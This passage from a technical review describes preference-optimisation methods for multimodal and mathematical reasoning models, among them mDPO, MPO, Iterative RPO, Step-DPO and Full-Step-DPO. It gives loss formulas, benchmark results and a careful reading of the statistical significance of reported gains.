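| LLaVA-v1.5, 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

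Plain DPO gave mixed results on both models, while mDPO clearly reduced hallucination. Bunny also mentioned fewer real objects after mDPO, so some of its improvement may come from caution. But its largest gain was on questions that wrongly assume something is in the picture, and a model can hardly notice that mistake without using the image. Its score on these questions rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, compared with 1.50 after plain DPO. Human experts judged mDPO's answers as good as or better than plain DPO's on 89% of the MMHal-Bench questions.

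Most of the benefit came from the image pairs. Bunny scored 2.36 on MMHal-Bench with the anchor but no image pairs, and 2.50 with the image pairs but no anchor, so the two worked much better together. Replacing the cropped image with a random one gave 2.81, possibly because an unrelated picture is too easy to reject.

More data did not help plain DPO in these tests. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with Silkie, whose MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 to 49.9 as they increased the training data from a fifth of VLFeedback to all of it, with no sign of levelling off. But they found almost no improvement below a fifth, which is about 16,000 instructions and several times as many pairs. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs, so their result may fall within that flat range. Nobody in these studies trained Silkie without images, so its gains at full scale could depend on the images more than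 Bunny's did.

### From hallucination to visual reasoning

Later work applied preference training to problems that need both an image and a chain of thought. Open models were bad at these. InternVL2-8B, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored lower on MathVista when it reasoned first (56.8) than when it answered directly (58.3). *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about three million preference pairs, built from the InternVL2 models' own answers to improve this reasoning.

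For questions with a known answer, they paired a correct solution with a wrong one. For open questions, they cut an answer in half and had the model finish it without the image. The original was the preferred answer, and the version finished without the image was the rejected one. Both share the same first half, so the comparison is between second halves written with and without the image. On Object HalBench, training on pairs made this way reduced the rate of hallucinated answers from 18.4% to 7.6%. RLAIF-V, a method that checks each claim in an answer separately, reached 7.3% but used about 1.7 times as many tokens per pair.

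Plain DPO on the large dataset could leave the model repeating itself or giving poor reasoning. The researchers therefore combined three losses in a method they called Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weights $w$ set the importance of each part. The quality loss is computed for each answer separately, and it pushes the winner's reward above a moving average of past rewards and the loser's below it. Its term for the winner has the same form as mDPO's anchor. The SFT loss applies only to the winner.

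| InternVL2-8B after | M3CoT, direct | M3CoT, with reasoning | MathVista, direct | MathVista, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| SFT on the winners | 63.9 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| MPO | 77.2 | 79.2 | 64.5 | 67.0 |

The headline gain of 8.7 points on MathVista is measured from direct answers before training to reasoned answers after it. When the model reasons both before and after training, the gain is 10.2 points, and SFT on the same preferred answers accounts for 7.4 of them. MPO's lead over SFT is much larger on M3CoT, a benchmark of science and common-sense questions, but the training data included questions from the benchmark's training set. MPO also improved a 76-billion-parameter model, raising its MathVista score from 67.5 to 70.9 and its MMMU score from 58.3 to 64.4.

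By August 2025, the same laboratory was using MPO to prepare models for online reinforcement learning. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models from one to 241 billion parameters, first with MPO and then with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weighs each answer as a whole instead of token by token. They regard offline methods such as DPO as needing less compute but usually limited to a lower final performance. Models of different sizes can share one set of MPO pairs, so the pairs don't have to be generated again for each model, and a model that has already improved produces better answers for the online stage to learn from. In their tests, models trained with MPO first reached higher scores in fewer online steps. The reported gain of up to 16% in reasoning over InternVL3 covers the whole upgrade, including new fine-tuning data, so it doesn't measure what MPO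 contributed.

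## Multi-step reasoning: Iterative RPO and Step-DPO

By early 2024, several groups had trained chat models with DPO in repeated rounds. The models got better at following instructions but improved little at reasoning, and some got worse. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Iterative RPO) and Step-DPO, both from that year, were meant to improve reasoning on problems with a known answer.

The main benchmarks for Iterative RPO and Step-DPO were GSM8K (school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems), and leading models now solve nearly all the problems in each. Even small models can now beat both methods' best MATH scores. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters to 81.3% on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The 2024 results are still useful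 for comparing training methods that start from the same model.

### One round of Iterative RPO

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Each round has four stages:

1. The model writes 30 solutions to every problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Solutions with the right answer become possible winners and the rest possible losers. The dataset's human-written solution joins the winners, so even a problem the model never solved has one.
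3. The program forms ten pairs per problem, each with a right and a wrong solution, and drops problems that the model always solved. This leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. The model trains on the pairs for up to 5,000 updates. The result is both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

Better models produce fewer wrong solutions to learn from. Pang and colleagues therefore made the sampling more random in later rounds, but on ARC-Challenge the number of preference pairs still fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

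The loss adds an SFT term for the winner to the usual DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the winner's length in tokens. Dividing by it gives an average per token, so long solutions don't dominate. The weight of the added term is $\alpha$. Pang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and chose 1.

The added term distinguishes between outcomes that have the same loss under plain DPO. In the first section's example, the DPO loss was 0.127 whether the winner's log-ratio had fallen to −5 or risen to +10. If the winner has 100 tokens and a starting log-probability of −50, the added term is 0.55 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. This brings the total loss to 0.677 and 0.527, so training favours the outcome in which the winner became more likely.

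| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the winners, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
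| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

GSM8K accuracy rose by 26 points over four rounds, though the last round added only about seven correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. When the most common answer among 32 solutions was used, the original model scored 70.7% and the final one 88.7%, a gain of 18 points.

The fairest comparison is with round 1 of Iterative RPO, because the other methods also trained only once. On the same GSM8K pairs, plain DPO scored 61.8%, below both SFT on the winners and SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions, which scored 63.5%. Adding the SFT term to DPO raised its score to 73.1%, and running SFT before DPO did not produce the same gain. The term made less difference on ARC-Challenge, where plain DPO was only two points behind round 1. On MATH, round 1 was less than a point better than SFT on the winners, so the rejected solutions seem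 to have contributed little at that stage.

### What the added term and the extra rounds contribute

Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of winners and losers during training on GSM8K. SFT on the winners also made the losers more likely, by almost as much, presumably because right and wrong solutions share much of their wording. Plain DPO made both less likely, as in the failure described earlier. DPO with the added term made the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

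These curves fit the GSM8K scores but don't fully explain accuracy on the other benchmarks. Plain DPO barely raised the winners' log-probability on ARC-Challenge and MATH, yet accuracy rose by five points on ARC-Challenge and did not rise on MATH.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a related explanation: plain DPO can teach a model to tell good chains from bad ones without teaching it to write good ones, and the winner may be very unlike what the model would write. The second point doesn't apply well to Iterative RPO, where the model writes nearly all the winners itself. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is needed when the solutions come from other models. The guide also shows that the combination now takes only a two-line setting in TRL, a training library.

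Pang and colleagues ran one round with twice as many pairs to check whether later rounds helped only by supplying more of them. That single round reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, so pairs from the improved model appear to help more than extra pairs from the old one. The difference is about two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a result), which is suggestive but not overwhelming.

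Their main baseline was STaR, which repeatedly trains a model by SFT on its own correct solutions. The table lists it as "SFT on the winners", and it ran for only one round. Doubling its data raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%. Nobody ran it for four rounds, so we don't know how much of Iterative RPO's final 81.6% depended on preference pairs. The baseline also differs from the original STaR. Xiong and colleagues explain that the original takes one solution per problem, restarts from the original model each round and reveals the answer to hard problems.

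### Step-DPO: comparing one step

Iterative RPO labels a whole solution by its final answer. Lai and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising the correct steps in a wrong solution. Suppose Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each, uses a coupon that takes 2 dollars off the bill, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?

| Step | The model's solution | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | Yes |
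| 2 | With the coupon, Ana pays 12 + 2 = 14 dollars. | No, this is the first error |
| 3 | Her change is 20 − 14 = 6 dollars. | Right method, wrong amount |

Plain DPO would make all three lines less likely. Step-DPO adds step 1 to the prompt and compares two versions of step 2. The loser is the line above, and the winner is "With the coupon, Ana pays 12 − 2 = 10 dollars." If the first error is at step $k$, and $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before it, the loss is

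$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w|x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w|x,s_{<k})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l|x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l|x,s_{<k})}\right]\right)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the winning and losing versions of that step. This is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter outputs.

Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such pairs in three stages. In error collection, the model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong final answers. In step localisation, GPT-4 or a person reads each solution up to the first wrong step, which becomes the loser. In rectification, the model generates several continuations from the last correct step. The researchers keep those that reach the right answer and take the first step of each as a winner. Because a faulty step can still lead to the right answer,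 GPT-4 or a person may check the winners too.

The model writes both versions of the step, and the judges only find errors. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% on MATH when trained on its own corrections and 55.1% when trained on corrections written by GPT-4. The difference is only about 35 problems out of 5,000, so this is weak evidence for on-policy data.

Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to six models that had already had SFT on mathematics. MATH accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.0 points, with the largest gains in the models of 70 billion parameters or more. GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.0 to 1.1 points. They also compared Step-DPO with plain DPO, using 5,000 training pairs for each:

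| Model | MATH before | After plain DPO | After Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B, after SFT | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

### How much of the headline score is Step-DPO's?

In the headline result, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, scored 70.8% on MATH after Step-DPO training. This was a gain of 1.4 points over the 69.4% that the original model scored when Lai and colleagues ran it with their own prompt. The original model's published score was 59.7%, so the prompt accounts for the rest of the 11-point difference. Lai and colleagues also stressed that the trained model beat GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with their prompt, the original model already beat the MATH scores they list for all three. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that an apparent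 gain in reasoning may come from prompting or from the structure of a benchmark.

MATH has 5,000 test problems. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.9 points. A gain of 1.4 points is then about 1.5 standard errors, which chance alone could plausibly produce. The 3.0-point gain of Qwen2-72B after SFT is about three standard errors, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

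A paired test would be more sensitive, because both versions of a model answered the same problems. It counts only the problems that one version solved and the other missed. If there were 500 such problems, for example, the 1.4-point gain, or 70 more problems solved, would be about three standard errors.

Results on harder tests were mixed. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, Qwen2-72B-Instruct fell from five correct answers to four, while the SFT version of Qwen2-72B rose from one to three. Xiong and colleagues later left AIME out of their comparison because results on so few problems were too noisy. On Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition problems, both models gained about three points.

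### Full-Step-DPO and a re-use in 2026

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that Step-DPO learns nothing from the steps after the first error and depends on GPT-4 or people to find that error. It also argues that Step-DPO is a way of building training data, since the loss is still ordinary DPO.

Their method compares whole solutions but gives each step its own weight. To get the weights, they train a second network to score steps. The model writes 32 solutions per problem, and every step receives the label of its solution's final answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These labels are crude, since a good step in a failed solution counts as bad. Over many solutions, though, steps that usually lead to right answers earn higher scores. If step $i$ has score $r_i$, its weight is

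$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

in a winner and a loser respectively. DPO then pushes hardest on the best steps of the winner and the worst steps of the loser. A $\gamma$ of zero weights all steps equally, and a very large one leaves a single step. Xu and colleagues used 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can then count more than 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution, which is a fairly gentle adjustment.

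| Model | MATH before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

For DeepSeekMath and Qwen2, Xu and colleagues tested the Step-DPO models that Lai's group had released. They found gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points, the same as Lai's group had reported, although the scores were slightly lower. Full-Step-DPO's lead over these models is half a point or less, well within chance variation. Its lead is larger on the other two models, which Xu's group trained with Step-DPO using Lai's public dataset. One of these was a version of Llama that Xu's group had made, so the dataset can't have contained steps generated by that model, and this may have put Step-DPO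 at a disadvantage.

Plain DPO lowered Qwen2-7B's score from 53.9% to 20.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the small gain Lai and colleagues found on the same model. The two groups used different pairs and training settings. A poor choice of $\beta$ alone probably doesn't explain the drop. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) varied $\beta$, which sets the strength of DPO's penalty, by a factor of 100, and a Llama model's average on six mathematics benchmarks stayed between 26.1% and 27.5%.

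Step-DPO also did worse on problems further from its training data. On 385 Chinese university entrance problems and 272 undergraduate science problems, it lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons, while Full-Step-DPO lowered it in one.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) used Step-DPO as a baseline on a newer model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Step-DPO raised the model's score from 64.2% to 66.8% on DeepMath, from 42.1% to 44.3% on HARDMath2 and from 38.5% to 40.1% on ProofNet. The paper's own method, which teaches a model to choose a solution strategy and replaces right-or-wrong labels with graded scores, reached 69.8%, 48.7% and 44.2%. Adding Step-DPO to it gained about two more points on each benchmark. Scores rose in every case, but each test had only 150 problems, so Step-DPO's own gains amount to two to four problems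 per test.

### Iterative DPO against online reinforcement learning

As these methods appeared, the leading work on reasoning moved to online reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) credits OpenAI's o1 models with showing that large-scale training of this kind improves long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the first comprehensive public study of it. *SIRI* (2025) describes Iterative RPO as an off-policy method that was applied to simple problems and achieved "modest gains" on GSM8K, which seems to understate a 26-point improvement.

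Two studies from 2025 compared the approaches directly on mathematics, with conflicting results. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Iterative DPO raised the average from 23.6% to 48.8%, but PPO reached 52.5% and GRPO 56.3%. Even repeated rounds of SFT on the model's own correct solutions reached 52.3%. Nearly two-thirds of iterative DPO's shortfall against GRPO came from Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2% and GRPO scored 45.5%. Their iterative DPO used the plain loss, without the term that Pang and colleagues had found important.

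Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO updates the model that generates its training solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection with known answers. Offline DPO used the original model to generate all solutions, online DPO switched to the latest model after every training update, and semi-online DPO did so every 10 or 100 updates.

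| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% |

The last four rows score about the same on MATH500, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, and all clearly beat offline DPO. For this model, training on fresh solutions mattered much more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Stale pairs may therefore explain part of iterative DPO's poor results in Xiong and colleagues' test, where it generated new solutions only between rounds. The disagreement is unresolved, though, because the studies also used different models and software, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model.

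Lanchantin and colleagues also added the SFT term to online and semi-online DPO and found no benefit. The winners' log-probabilities had not fallen much, so the term had little to correct. When they divided the term by length, as Iterative RPO does, it tended to favour shorter answers. The term therefore seems to be a remedy for falling log-probabilities in particular, and models trained on frequently refreshed pairs may not need it.

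Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and solutions could become very short if the researchers kept the original reference model instead of updating it. The model's word choice also became less varied as training went on, under both DPO and GRPO.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) concludes that DPO saves computation but gives up the exploration that reinforcement learning offers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast for DPO on fixed pairs, whose computing profile is close to that of SFT. In an early comparison from *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024), DPO methods finished in under 16 hours on four GPUs, while PPO and GRPO took more than 40. Online DPO loses much of this advantage because it also has to generate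 solutions. Semi-online DPO keeps some of it because many machines can generate the solutions for the next 100 updates in parallel.

Researchers still use iterative DPO to train small models that learn from a larger one. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions about legal documents. A stronger model wrote a flawed and a corrected argument, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the small model was more confident in the flawed one. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 87% to 97% on questions about contracts, though SFT on the corrected arguments also contributed to that gain.
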